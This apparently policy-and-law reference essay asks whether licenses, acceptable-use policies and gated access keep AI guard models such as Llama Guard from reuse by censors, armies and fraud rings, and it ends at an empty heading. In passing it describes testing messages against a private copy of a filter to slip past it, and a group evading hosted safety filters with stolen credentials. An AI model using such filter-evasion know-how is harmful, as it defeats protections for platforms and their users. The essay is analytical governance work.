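# Licenses, acceptable-use policies and gated access as limits on repurposing AI safety tools

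## Safety tools, likely misusers and the ways release is restricted

AI safety tools are software and models made to find, block or test for harmful AI behavior or content. Companies and research groups give many of them away, partly so outsiders can inspect them and partly so small firms don't have to build their own. But a program that removes abuse from a forum can also remove complaints about the government, and a censor, an army or a criminal group may want it for such a purpose. Repurposing means using a safety tool in a way its developer forbids or did not intend. Developers try to limit it by setting license terms, requiring approval before download, running the tool only on their own computers, or publishing its rules but not the model. How effective these limits are depends on how the tools work, who wants them, and what those people could use instead.

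### What a guard model takes in and gives out

The safety tool best suited to repurposing is the guard model, which labels text or images as allowed or forbidden under a set of rules. A company typically puts one between its users and a chatbot, or uses one to check forum posts before they appear, and blocks whatever the model flags.

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta (2023) trained a general language model to work as a safety filter. Its input has four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories with plain descriptions, an instruction to check either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, the conversation itself, and the format of the answer. The output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and an "unsafe" verdict includes the codes of the categories violated. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, the chatbot suggests stealing one from a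 zoo, and the filter labels the reply unsafe under criminal planning. The first word of the output also has a probability, so the operator can set a threshold to make the filter stricter or more lenient. The model card for a successor, Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, lists 14 categories, from violent crimes to false information about how to vote, and eight supported languages.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that gives operators more freedom. The operator writes a content policy and submits it with the content to be checked, and the model returns a verdict and the reasoning behind it. Because OpenAI did not train a particular policy into the model, a gaming forum can use it to screen for talk of cheating, and a review site can use it to screen for fake reviews.

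Suppose two operators use the same model to label an invented message, "Mayor Ruiz lied about the flood money and should resign." The first operator's anti-harassment policy forbids threats, slurs and repeated abuse but allows criticism of public conduct, so the correct label is "allowed". The second operator's policy forbids accusing officials of wrongdoing or calling for their removal, so the correct label is "forbidden". In both cases, the model has to identify whom the message is about, what it alleges, and whether that fits a written description. A good anti-harassment filter must recognize criticism of an official in order to allow it, so a developer who removed that ability would get a filter that mistakenly blocks the mayor's critics.

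Training can also teach guard models to apply only the rules they are given. Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the list in some training examples and changed the label to "safe". In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model on identical content with contradictory labels under different policies, and wrote that the wisdom of those labels was "immaterial to the training process". A model trained this way has no standard of its own for rejecting a bad rule. A safety policy can also closely resemble a censor's. The default rules in *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), written for a guard model at the Chinese company Ant Group, include a category for politically sensitive content, which covers "attacks on political figures".

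Some guard models follow new rules poorly. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared models against hand labels for 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful posts that the model finds. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in their place. The general model Meta built it from scored 0.44. Only about 27 of those posts were harmful, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but Llama Guard 4 also trailed on the other sets that contained harmful posts. A censor who downloaded it and only replaced its rules would get a poor tool.

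That censor could still retrain it if given the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement or permission. Retraining can take few resources. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) retrained Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 local prompts at the laboratories of a Taiwanese telecom company, using one workstation with one graphics card, and raised its F1 score on Taiwanese text by 0.289. They wanted an ordinary safety filter that recognizes local slang and political vocabulary. Once others have the weights, the developer has no technical means of limiting retraining to aims like theirs.

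### Four kinds of user

A state censor or security service wants to label every post under its own rules and in its own languages. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite a Freedom House count of at least 21 countries whose laws require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavored political, social or religious speech. They also cite Russia's communications regulator, which openly filters online content this way. Such an agency would rather run the tool on its own machines, because a foreign supplier could otherwise see its secret rules and citizens' messages, or switch the service off. Press exposure does little to deter it, and a foreign court's judgment does even less unless the agency has money or staff within the court's reach. The laws in the Freedom House count apply to platforms, however, so the person operating the filter may well be a private employee carrying out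 a ministry's demands.

There is little evidence about armies' use of guard models. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warns more generally about the misuse of civilian AI for influence operations, cyberattacks and weapons development. An army would more plausibly use a guard model to sort large volumes of captured or public text, or to keep its own chatbot within its instructions. Armies fear leaks and dependence, so they want software that runs on a closed network and keeps running in a war. In a democracy, an army also answers to lawyers, procurement rules and a parliament, so a license term can matter to it in a way it would not to a secret police force.

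A criminal group with a private copy of the filter that protects a payment service or a chatbot can learn which messages get through before it sends any. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, published by the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Lopez Conte (2026) argues that the risks from the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors are growing and that policy has not kept pace. The group fears being identified through a name on an application form, a card payment or a server log more than it fears breaching a license, which adds very little to the charges that a fraud ring already risks.

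A law-abiding company wants a cheap filter that works for its customers. One example is Chunghwa Telecom, where Chu and colleagues work. Chinese is not among Llama Guard 3's eight languages, so the telecom's researchers had to adapt the model. They chose the version with eight billion weights partly because it fits on affordable graphics cards. A company like this reads the license because it fears a lawsuit, a customer's auditor and, above all, losing a component after it has built a product around it.

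### Five forms of release

Developers' release choices for guard models range from open download to no release at all. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, a permissive license that allows any use and requires little more than attribution. The larger version fits on a single data-center graphics card, according to OpenAI's model card. In its *USAGE POLICY* for one of the general models in the same family, OpenAI asks users to comply with applicable law, which does little to restrict a ministry because its own government writes that law. Zentropi, the company that developed CoPE, chose an OpenRAIL license, which gives broad permission to use and adapt a model but includes a list of forbidden uses.

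Meta's Llama Guard models are gated on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and subject to Meta's own license, according to the documentation page *llama guard* from the software company Mozilla.ai. Applicants get access to a gated model only after they give details and the developer approves. Customers of OpenAI's older Moderation API never receive a model. They send text to OpenAI's computers and get back labels from categories that OpenAI has fixed in advance.

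Bluesky is an example of the last form. It publishes its community guidelines and label definitions, but not the instructions for its human moderators. Majumdar and colleagues report that the classifier behind six of the nine main labels belongs to an outside supplier, Hive. An outsider can copy the published rules but needs another model to apply them.

| Form of release | Example | Who has the weights | What stands in a misuser's way |
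|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive license | gpt-oss-safeguard | Anyone | Almost nothing |
| License with forbidden uses | CoPE | Anyone | Legal action after the fact |
| Gated download | Llama Guard 3 | Approved applicants | Refusal at the gate, then the license |
| Hosted access | OpenAI's Moderation API | The supplier | Logs, fixed categories, loss of the account |
| Published policy without weights | Bluesky's moderation rules | The platform's supplier | The need to find or build a model |

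The release terms in the first three rows differ considerably, but they make little practical difference once a model has been downloaded. A ministry that has downloaded gpt-oss-safeguard, CoPE or Llama Guard 3 can run and retrain it offline, and the developer will not find out unless someone discloses it.

### A test for deterrence

Whether a restriction stops a given user comes down to a comparison of costs. The test below is this reference's own device, a piece of rough arithmetic and not a result from the literature. A restriction deters a user only if

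C + pS > V

Here C is the money and effort needed to get around the restriction, p the chance of being caught, S the penalty that follows, and V the tool's advantage over the best substitute, another tool that does nearly the same job without the restriction. License terms affect only p and S. A gate adds to C, since a refused applicant must lie or find a middleman. Hosted access can raise both C and p, because the supplier keeps the weights and sees the traffic.

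Suppose a restricted guard model is worth $50,000 a year more to a company than the best substitute (all numbers here are invented). The company could get access by lying on the application form, at a cost of $2,000 in staff time. It estimates a 10 percent chance of being discovered, in which case a lawsuit and lost customers would cost it $1 million. The expected cost is $2,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $102,000, about twice the benefit, so the company does not use the model.

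A ministry wants the same model, gains the same $50,000 from it, and pays a middleman $5,000 for a copy. Journalists and researchers watch the ministry closely, so its chance of discovery is higher than the company's, say 50 percent. But no court in its own country will hear the developer's claim, and the embarrassment costs the ministry perhaps $10,000. Its total expected cost is 5,000 + 0.5 × 10,000 = $10,000, far less than the $50,000 gain, so it takes the tool. Better detection would not help much, because even at p = 1 the total is only $15,000. The developer would have to raise C or find a penalty that matters to the ministry.

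If the free substitute improves until the restricted model is worth only $8,000 more, the inequality also holds for the ministry, since $10,000 exceeds $8,000. The restriction then counts as a success, but the ministry continues censoring with the substitute. V therefore also limits how much good a restriction can do, because a user who gives up the tool loses only its advantage over the next best one. Real users will not know these quantities exactly, and a security service does not value everything in dollars, so the test is better for sorting cases than for measuring them.

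V already looks small for several well-known guard models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a family of guard models from China, released under Apache 2.0, that cover 119 languages and dialects. The largest version averaged an F1 of 90.0 out of 100 on seven English test sets of user prompts, compared with 79.4 for Llama Guard 3. The Qwen Team raised that average by using the better of the model's two modes, strict or loose, for each set, but either mode alone still averages about 86. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard model with only three billion weights that accepts its safety question in plain language. In its developers' tests, it matches or beats models nearly seven times its size on text.

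A would-be censor does not need a guard model. In Majumdar and colleagues' comparison, Google's general-purpose Gemma 4, whose weights anyone can download, scored 0.52 on random Bluesky posts when given the full policy, more than double Llama Guard 4's result. Google's hosted Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60, but on posts that resembled ones Bluesky had already flagged, the two were closer, at 0.83 for Gemini and 0.81 for Gemma. The tests covered categories such as sexual content, threats and self-harm but had no rule against criticizing officials, so a ministry's own V could be larger or smaller. If it is close to these figures, though, the gate on Llama Guard passes the test mainly because a ministry has little reason to seek access.

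## What the license terms forbid

A ministry that wanted to use Llama Guard would have to accept Meta's general terms for Llama, because Llama Guard has no license of its own. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) covers Llama Guard 3, and the Llama 4 license covers Llama Guard 4. Both licenses cover models that generate text as well as models that only classify it, and most of the uses they forbid concern generation.

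### How the Llama terms bind a user

A user accepts Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model. On paper, the terms therefore also cover someone who copies the weights from a colleague and never sees the form. The user gets a free, worldwide right to run, copy and alter the model, and in exchange must obey "applicable laws and regulations" and Meta's acceptable-use policy. The policy is on a separate web page, but the license makes it part of the agreement. Anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the license, which includes the policy's address. If a user breaches a term, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model.

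This arrangement lets Meta move or reword the list without reissuing the license. *Change record* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, shows that Meta moved the Llama 3 policy to a new web address on August 13, 2026, without changing the forbidden uses.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* groups prohibited uses under five headings: violating the law or other people's rights, activities that risk death or injury, deceiving people, hiding a system's known dangers from its users, and working with outside tools designed for unlawful ends. Users of Llama 4 also promise not to let others do any of this. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* has neither the last heading nor the Llama 4 policy's clause against removing "usage restrictions or other safety measures".

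That clause seems written for safety tools, but it may also restrict legitimate researchers. A criminal who studies Llama Guard to slip messages past a payment company's filter probably breaches it, and so might a researcher who attacks the same filter to find its weaknesses. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites researchers and government agencies whose plans are forbidden or unclear to write in, and promises to consider each request case by case.

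Meta depends on other people to report breaches. Its policy gives an email address for reports, and Meta states that it cannot see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless the user sends or publishes them. The license requires products built on Llama to display the words "Built with Llama", but a secret police force is unlikely to comply. A citizen whose post disappears cannot tell whether Llama Guard, another model or a clerk removed it, so a useful tip would probably have to come from inside the ministry or its contractor.

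### The censor and the question of whose law counts

No clause in the Llama 4 policy names censorship, surveillance or political speech. A case against a ministry that filters dissent would have to rest on broader clauses, most of which are hard to apply to filtering. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, examined the policies of 30 developers and found that their content rules generally apply only to attempts to make a model generate forbidden material. When a ministry runs the complaint about Mayor Ruiz through Llama Guard, the model generates only a verdict and a category code. Meta's rules against defamation and spam cover what a user publishes, so they are hard to apply to a ministry that deletes what other people publish.

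The rule against disinformation comes a little closer to applying. Meta defines the term to include information presented to lead people to a false conclusion, and a news feed stripped of every complaint misleads its readers. But the policy forbids "generating, promoting, or furthering" disinformation, and it would be hard to argue that those words cover deletion.

The remaining ban is on violating "the law or others' rights". Meta does not specify whose law. The natural reading is the law of the country where the user operates, and under that reading the ministry does not violate the ban. In some of the countries that Freedom House counted, a platform would break local law by failing to filter.

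The license also provides that California law governs the contract, but this only settles which law a court uses to interpret the agreement. It does not extend California's statutes to a ministry's conduct at home, and the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution restrains only American governments. The phrase "others' rights" could more plausibly cover censorship, since international human-rights law protects freedom of expression. But Meta's examples under that heading concern matters such as harassment, discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, and the policy never mentions human rights. A developer who wanted to rule out state censorship would have to prohibit it by name and state that the prohibition applies even where local law permits it.

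Meta grants companies based in the European Union no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. It places no such restriction on companies in heavily censored countries unless trade sanctions apply to them.

Some other developers had gone further on surveillance by 2024. Klyman lists the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, but not Meta, as restricting it to some extent. Google's policy covered "tracking or monitoring people without their consent". The survey also includes policies that directly support state censorship. The Chinese developers Baidu and DeepSeek forbade users to generate content "subverting state power" or "damaging the honor and interests of the state", wording that closely follows Chinese regulatory guidance.

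### Protest monitoring, armies and fraud

A security service that monitors protests comes closer to breaching Meta's policy than the ministry does. The policy forbids espionage without defining it, but the word usually means spying on foreign states, and a service that reads its own citizens' posts to predict a march will call that policing. The policy also forbids collecting or inferring private information, including a person's identity, "unless you have obtained the right to do so" under applicable law, and surveillance statutes are written to grant that right.

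The best argument against the service rests on the policy's heading on death and injury, which covers assisting in planning activities that put people at risk of bodily harm and makes no exception for lawful ones. If police beat marchers whom the model helped them find, the service has arguably broken the policy, whatever local law allows. But someone would have to connect the beatings to the software, and the argument would not apply to a service that only kept files on the marchers.

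The terms are much clearer about military use. Meta bans any use related to "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", again with no exception for lawful use. An army that sorts captured documents with Llama Guard is therefore in breach, and on the text alone this applies equally to Brazil's army and Russia's.

In November 2024, Meta announced an exception to its ban on military use. US government agencies and their contractors could use Llama, including agencies working on defense and national security, and Meta extended the offer to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Days earlier, the press had reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on a Llama model. Meta did not add the exception to its public list of prohibited uses, and the policy for Llama 4, released five months later, still bans military use outright.

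Klyman had already pointed out a problem with such private arrangements. The developer and its clients know where a model is in use, while regulators and the public may believe the published ban is being followed. The exception also means that the clause now lets Meta choose which armies may use Llama, and a neutral country's procurement lawyer cannot tell from the text how Meta would choose.

Meta's policy forbids criminal activity, fraud, spam, impersonation and malicious code, so a fraud ring violates several of its terms. A ring that tests its messages on a private copy of Llama Guard is furthering fraud, even though the model only classifies them. Jurisdiction matters little here because fraud is a crime almost everywhere.

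Even a clear prohibition needs enforcement, and developers used to disclose very little about theirs. Klyman reports results from Stanford's 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which graded ten leading developers on what they made public. All ten published their permitted and forbidden uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. These figures are now three years old and may not reflect current practice. Most of the ten kept their model weights private and could monitor their own traffic, so some of those that disclosed nothing about enforcement were able to check for violations.

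### Responsible AI Licenses

Developers with fewer legal resources than Meta often start from a Responsible AI License (RAIL), a template license with behavioral-use clauses, which limit what people may do with a model rather than how they may copy it. The guard model CoPE has one of these, an OpenRAIL license. One widely used version is BigScience OpenRAIL-M, whose preamble is reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of license texts. People who adapt a model under it may choose different license terms for the result, but they must keep at least the same use restrictions.

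*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) studies an online generator for these licenses. A developer first chooses research-only, proprietary or open terms, then selects whether the license covers a model, source code or an application. The generator inserts 10 mandatory clauses and offers 15 optional ones. Between March 2024 and May 2025, people used it to make 308 licenses, not counting obvious tests. More than half covered models and nearly half covered source code.

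Developers most often chose clauses forbidding deception, law-breaking and malware. They least often chose those about death, bodily harm and warfare, so small developers' licenses tend to lack the clause an army would most plainly breach. McDuff and colleagues suspect that people found it hard to imagine a text model injuring anyone, and they expect clauses about such harms to become more common as AI moves into robots.

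BigScience's license is a little better than Meta's on whose law counts. It forbids uses that violate any applicable national, federal, state, local or international law, so a lawyer could cite the UN covenant that protects free expression. But the covenant allows restrictions for national security and public order, which are the reasons censoring governments give, and China has signed the covenant but never ratified it.

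The restrictions may pass from one user to the next, but the licensor does not automatically learn what those users do with the model. Open-source projects use automated scanners to find their code inside other products. As McDuff and colleagues note, a scanner can detect a licensed component but is much less able to detect whether someone is using it for a forbidden purpose. They suggest fingerprints in models and watermarks in outputs as partial remedies. A fingerprint might help identify a leaked guard model if an investigator could query it, but a one-word verdict has almost no room for a watermark's hidden pattern.

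### A permissive license with a usage policy beside it

OpenAI took a different approach with its guard model, releasing it under Apache 2.0 "and our gpt-oss usage policy" (*gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, 2025). That policy's request to obey applicable law restrains a ministry no more than the same demand in Meta's license does. A longer list of forbidden uses would not help much, because such a list is in tension with a permissive license.

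Apache 2.0 irrevocably permits any use of the model, but OpenAI's usage policy forbids some uses. A user who breaks the policy still has the Apache license, because nothing in that license makes it depend on a separate document. OpenAI could accuse the user of breaking a promise, but it would struggle to argue that the user had no license to run the model. It is unclear whether a court would enforce the promise.

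The conflict gets worse when a user passes the model on to others. If a company retrains gpt-oss-safeguard on Thai text and posts the result, Apache 2.0 requires it to include the license, keep existing notices and mark the files it changed. The company does not have to pass on the usage policy, so someone who downloads the Thai version may never hear of it. OpenAI could mention the policy in the notice file that must accompany copies, but under Apache 2.0 that file is for information only and cannot change the license.

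Llama and RAIL licenses deal with this by requiring every later distributor to pass on the restrictions. OpenAI could not do the same and still call the license Apache 2.0. It would also lose much of Apache's advantage, since corporate lawyers already know the text and can approve a new model quickly. A separate policy lets OpenAI keep that advantage and still state how it wants its models used. Microsoft has done something similar with its Phi models. McDuff and colleagues describe these as coming under open-source licenses, with guidance about obeying the law and taking care in high-risk uses.

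### How common use restrictions are

McDuff and colleagues also counted the licenses of 1,704,180 models on Hugging Face. They report behavioral-use clauses on 12.1 percent of models and open-source licenses on 61.5 percent. Those cannot be shares of all the models, because fewer than 650,000 had any license, and 61.5 percent of 1.7 million would be more than a million. They must be shares of the licensed models, which works out as follows:

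| License | Share of licensed models | Approximate number | Share of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| With behavioral-use clauses | 12.1% | 79,000 | 4.6% |
| Open source | 61.5% | 400,000 | 23% |
| Other | 26.4% | 172,000 | 10% |
| None given | – | 1,054,000 | 62% |

About one model in 20 on the site carried use restrictions. Every model counts equally in that figure, however widely it is used, so restrictions on a few popular families such as Llama could affect far more users than 4.6 percent suggests. The trend is also unclear. An earlier study by several of the same researchers found that the share rose from almost nothing to over 20 percent in the 18 months after mid-2022. If the two counts used the same base, the share has since fallen, even though McDuff and colleagues write of growing adoption.

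Developers have both added and dropped use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues note that the image generator Stable Diffusion began with restrictions, dropped them for an open-source license and later restored them. DeepSeek attached behavioral-use clauses to its V3 model and then released R1 under the MIT license, which has none. McDuff and colleagues interpret such reversals as a sign that developers care about misuse but are unsure what effect the clauses will have, since nobody has standardized them or tested them in court.

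Meta has since adopted a permissive license for a smaller model but kept its own terms for a stronger one. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced a new general-purpose Meta model on August 10, 2026, under Apache 2.0. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the "clean" license as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old". Two months later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presented a much larger model under another license, the Muse Model License, with "limited commercial terms".

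The smaller model may be more useful to a would-be censor. According to Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for a compressed version, it was trained on data in more than 100 languages and runs on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. It is not a guard model, and how well it applies a content policy would need testing. But a ministry deterred by the Llama policy can now get a capable model from the same company under a license that forbids no uses. This lowers V, the advantage of Llama Guard over the best substitute.

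### The dispute over "open source"

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, rejects use restrictions on principle. Its tradition rests on four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study it, to share it, and to share changed versions. A license that forbids military use violates the first freedom, even if its aim is good. The Initiative's Open Source AI Definition keeps this position and adds requirements for training data and code, so even a model under Apache 2.0 may not meet it.

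The principle reflects a practical worry that software builders, who combine many components, would have to check every product against each component's list of forbidden uses. Freedom to run a program for any purpose also means that users need not ask the developer whether a particular plan is acceptable. Meta asks users to do this when their case is unclear. The OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, lists the Llama 4 license as one the Initiative does not recognize. In answering whether Llama is open source, Meta calls its terms a "bespoke commercial license".

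The licensors reply that they restrict very little and need a legal basis for acting against misuse. The OpenRAIL-M preamble in ScanCode LicenseDB says the restrictions cover "very specific scenarios", so that the licensor can enforce the license if misuse occurs. McDuff and colleagues add that they want the clauses to be optional for developers. Klyman argues that most companies and individuals are not bad actors, and that many will follow a clear list even if nobody enforces it.

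Klyman's argument is persuasive for law-abiding companies, which have customers and auditors to satisfy, but those companies also bear the burden that worries the Open Source Initiative. The licensors would have a stronger case if they aimed their bans at the worst uses, which Meta often does not do. Meta's policy bans the operation of critical infrastructure, and Meta gives the example that an electric company may not use Llama to help manage the city of Burlington's power grid. The policy has no explicit rule against a ministry using Llama Guard to delete complaints about that grid.

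## Whether the terms can be enforced in law

Suppose an engineer leaks proof that a private contractor runs a retrained copy of Llama Guard for a ministry and uses it to delete complaints about officials. Even if a judge read Meta's acceptable-use policy as forbidding this, which is far from certain, Meta could not switch off a model on someone else's computers. It could end the contractor's license, but to make the contractor stop, it would have to sue and show that the contractor had violated one of its legal rights.

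In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley reviewed the possible legal claims and found most of them doubtful. A license gives permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. If anyone may lawfully copy a model's weights, Meta has nothing to license, and the contractor loses little when Meta withdraws its permission.

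### Copyright in the weights

American copyright protects original expression by a human author, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that model weights have a human author. Meta's engineers chose Llama Guard's training examples and size, but a computer set its eight billion weights automatically, adjusting them until the model's answers fitted the labels. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) follow this reasoning in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, though they note that there is no settled precedent.

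*Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, gives a second reason. Copyright doesn't protect systems or methods of operation, however valuable they are. In *Baker v. Selden*, a 19th-century case about a book on bookkeeping, the Supreme Court let the author control copies of the book but not the use of the bookkeeping method. The essay treats model weights as unprotected too, because they make a program work and nobody can read them as expression.

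There are reasonable arguments that copyright could protect model weights. It already protects compiled computer programs, which are also long strings of numbers that people can't read, although a compiled program is translated from text that a programmer wrote and weights have no such source text. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a legal blog post first published in 2024, adds that the people who direct the training might control the result closely enough to count as its authors. The post treats the objection about function as harder to overcome in Europe, where the EU's top court has held that expression dictated by technical function is not original.

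Copyright probably covers the parts of the Llama Guard release that people wrote, including the category descriptions, the documentation and the code that loads the model. This is little help against a censor, who replaces Meta's categories and can run the weights with other software.

European developers may also have a database right in their model weights. A 1996 EU directive protects databases for 15 years if their maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. A piece published by Wolters Kluwer argues that a file of weights could qualify, and that a retrained copy would still fall under the original maker's right if it kept a substantial part of the file. This would give license terms some force beyond contract law. However, the EU court counts money spent on collecting existing material but not on creating new material, and the weights did not exist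 before training. The piece responds that training merely organizes information already in the data, but this argument seems strained. The right is also limited to makers based in the EU, so it would not help Meta or OpenAI.

Two European rulings from November 2025 addressed whether a model's weights contained copies of someone else's work. The High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights did not store them. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics, which the models reproduced in response to simple requests. Such a finding gives the copyright holder a claim against the developer, but it doesn't establish that the developer owns the weights.

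According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), if a Llama 3 model's weights contain a copy of a protected work, a company that downloads the model to its server makes another copy, which infringes copyright in the United States unless fair use excuses it. A songwriter might therefore have a copyright claim against the ministry's contractor even when Meta has none.

### Conditions and mere promises

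If a court did find copyright in weights, Meta would still have to show that the contractor infringed it. An owner who licenses a work generally gives up the right to sue the licensee for infringement, unless the licensee goes beyond what the license permits. Much depends on whether the broken term was a condition or a promise. "You may copy my song, provided that you print my name on it" sets a condition, and someone who leaves the name off has copied without permission. "You may copy my song, and you agree to send me a postcard" adds a promise, and someone who sends no postcard has broken a contract but has not infringed the copyright.

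The main software precedent is the Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a volunteer project that gave away software for programming model trains. A commercial rival allegedly copied some of its files into a competing product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the changes, all of which the license required. The trial judge thought the license so broad that Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract, and refused an injunction. The appeals court held that copying without meeting the license's terms could be copyright infringement, because the license described those terms as "conditions" and granted its rights "provided that" users met them. *Breach of Conditions in Free and Open Source Software Licenses* (Berquist, 2008) concluded that the ruling strengthened public licenses that spell out their conditions.

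The Jacobsen ruling helps Meta less than it helped Jacobsen. Both sides in that case accepted that Jacobsen owned a copyright in the files, but a model developer would struggle to establish that it owns one in its model. The wording of Meta's license is also open to dispute, because a court could read the requirement that use "must comply" with the policy as either a condition or a promise.

Better drafting might not solve the problem. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played World of Warcraft automatically, the federal appeals court that covers California held that breaking a license condition is infringement only if the condition concerns a right that copyright gives, such as copying or distributing. Otherwise, a software company could make anything it disliked an infringement by banning it in the license. Jacobsen's terms covered how people changed and distributed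 his files, whereas a ban on censorship covers what someone does with the model's verdicts. A developer with a valid copyright would therefore have a better case against a user who distributed the model without its license than against one who used it to silence critics.

### Whether the user agreed to anything

A contract claim requires an agreement but not a copyright. American courts readily find an agreement when a user has clicked a button marked "I agree", even if the user never opened the terms. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, quote Lemley's 2006 finding that every court to consider such click-through agreements had enforced them. They also found terms attached to all 86 AI tools in their sample.

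Courts are much less willing to enforce terms that sit behind a link and claim to bind anyone who uses the site than terms users must actively accept. They ask whether a reasonable user would have noticed the link, and often find that the user would not have. In *Putting GenAI on Notice*, Atkinson (2025) thinks most licenses on Hugging Face resemble these linked terms, because the license appears as a small icon or link among many others. Llama Guard's gate is therefore legally useful even if it turns away few applicants, because it gives Meta a record of who accepted the terms.

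Many model developers don't link to an acceptable-use policy. Chae and colleagues checked the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found a policy for 106 of them, or 21.2 percent. Across the whole site, about one model in 20 carries behavioral-use clauses, so popular models are more likely to have restrictions. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2 percent of the 500. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but neither their download pages nor their licenses mention it, so it would be hard to prove that a user agreed to it.

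If a middleman downloaded Llama Guard through Meta's gate and sold the contractor a copy, Meta has a contract with the middleman. Its license is written to bind everyone who uses the model, but a contract ordinarily binds only the people who agreed to it. Meta's best argument would be that the license file came with the weights and the contractor used the model after seeing it. That argument would fail if the middleman had deleted the file. Atkinson makes a similar argument, presented as new, about companies whose bots copy a website's terms along with its content.

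Responsible AI Licenses have the same weakness. Klyman cites an argument that the developer cannot sue users who got the model from someone else, and that the people who passed it on have no duty to enforce the restrictions.

Copyright would have closed this gap, because anyone who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission, even if they have never dealt with the owner. That is why Jacobsen did not need a signature from his rival. If copyright does not protect a file, someone who copies it without having agreed to any terms has not wronged the developer.

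Meta might gain little by suing, even over a clear breach of contract. Courts normally award money to make up for the loss a breach caused, and Meta, which gives Llama Guard away, loses no money when a ministry deletes a post. A judge could order the contractor to stop, but the trial judge in Jacobsen's case refused such an order because a breach of contract, unlike copyright infringement at that time, carried no presumption of irreparable harm. The person harmed is the citizen whose post was deleted, who has no contract to sue under.

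### Whether copyright law displaces the contract

Contract law in the United States is state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. It can do so even for things that copyright doesn't protect. If Congress meant everyone to be free to copy something, a state court would undo that choice by enforcing a contract against copying it.

Appeals courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a license term. *Shadow Derivatives* contrasts three cases. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, the court let the seller of a database that copyright did not cover hold a buyer to the license in the box, because a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only its parties. In *Vault v. Quaid*, the court refused to enforce a license term that gave a software company copyright-like control over how its program worked. In *Bowers v. Baystate*, the Federal Circuit enforced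 a ban on taking a program apart to study it, though a dissenting judge said this nullified the public's fair-use rights. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York rejected the lyrics site Genius's contract claim against Google for copying its transcriptions. Henderson and Lemley think this newer trend could undermine many AI terms.

A ban on censorship or warfare should be more likely than most terms to survive preemption by federal copyright law. Copyright lets an owner control copying, adapting and distributing a work, but not the purpose for which a lawful user applies it, so a promise not to use a model for war is hard to equate with a right under copyright. Terms that forbid users to train rival models on a model's outputs look much more like an attempt to own knowledge, and Henderson and Lemley expect them to fare worse than responsible-use terms. For Meta's claim against the contractor,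 the lack of an agreement is probably a bigger obstacle than preemption.

### Circumvention and computer intrusion

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, another federal law, forbids people to break a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. A gated download is arguably such a lock, but this claim again depends on the file being protected by copyright, and it is unclear whether lying on an access form counts as breaking a lock. The gate also doesn't control access to the file after it has been downloaded.

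The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. The contractor runs Llama Guard on its own computers, which it is plainly authorized to use. Using permitted access for a forbidden purpose is not a crime under the Act either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a license-plate database for money had not violated the Act, because his job entitled him to use the database. It is less clear whether the Act covers an applicant who lied to get through Hugging Face's gate, though fraud would be the more natural claim.

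These laws are more useful to a supplier that keeps its model on its own servers. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into its hosted OpenAI service and evade the safety filters. Microsoft was able to rely on both laws because the defendants had entered its computers.

### When the defendant is a state or a criminal

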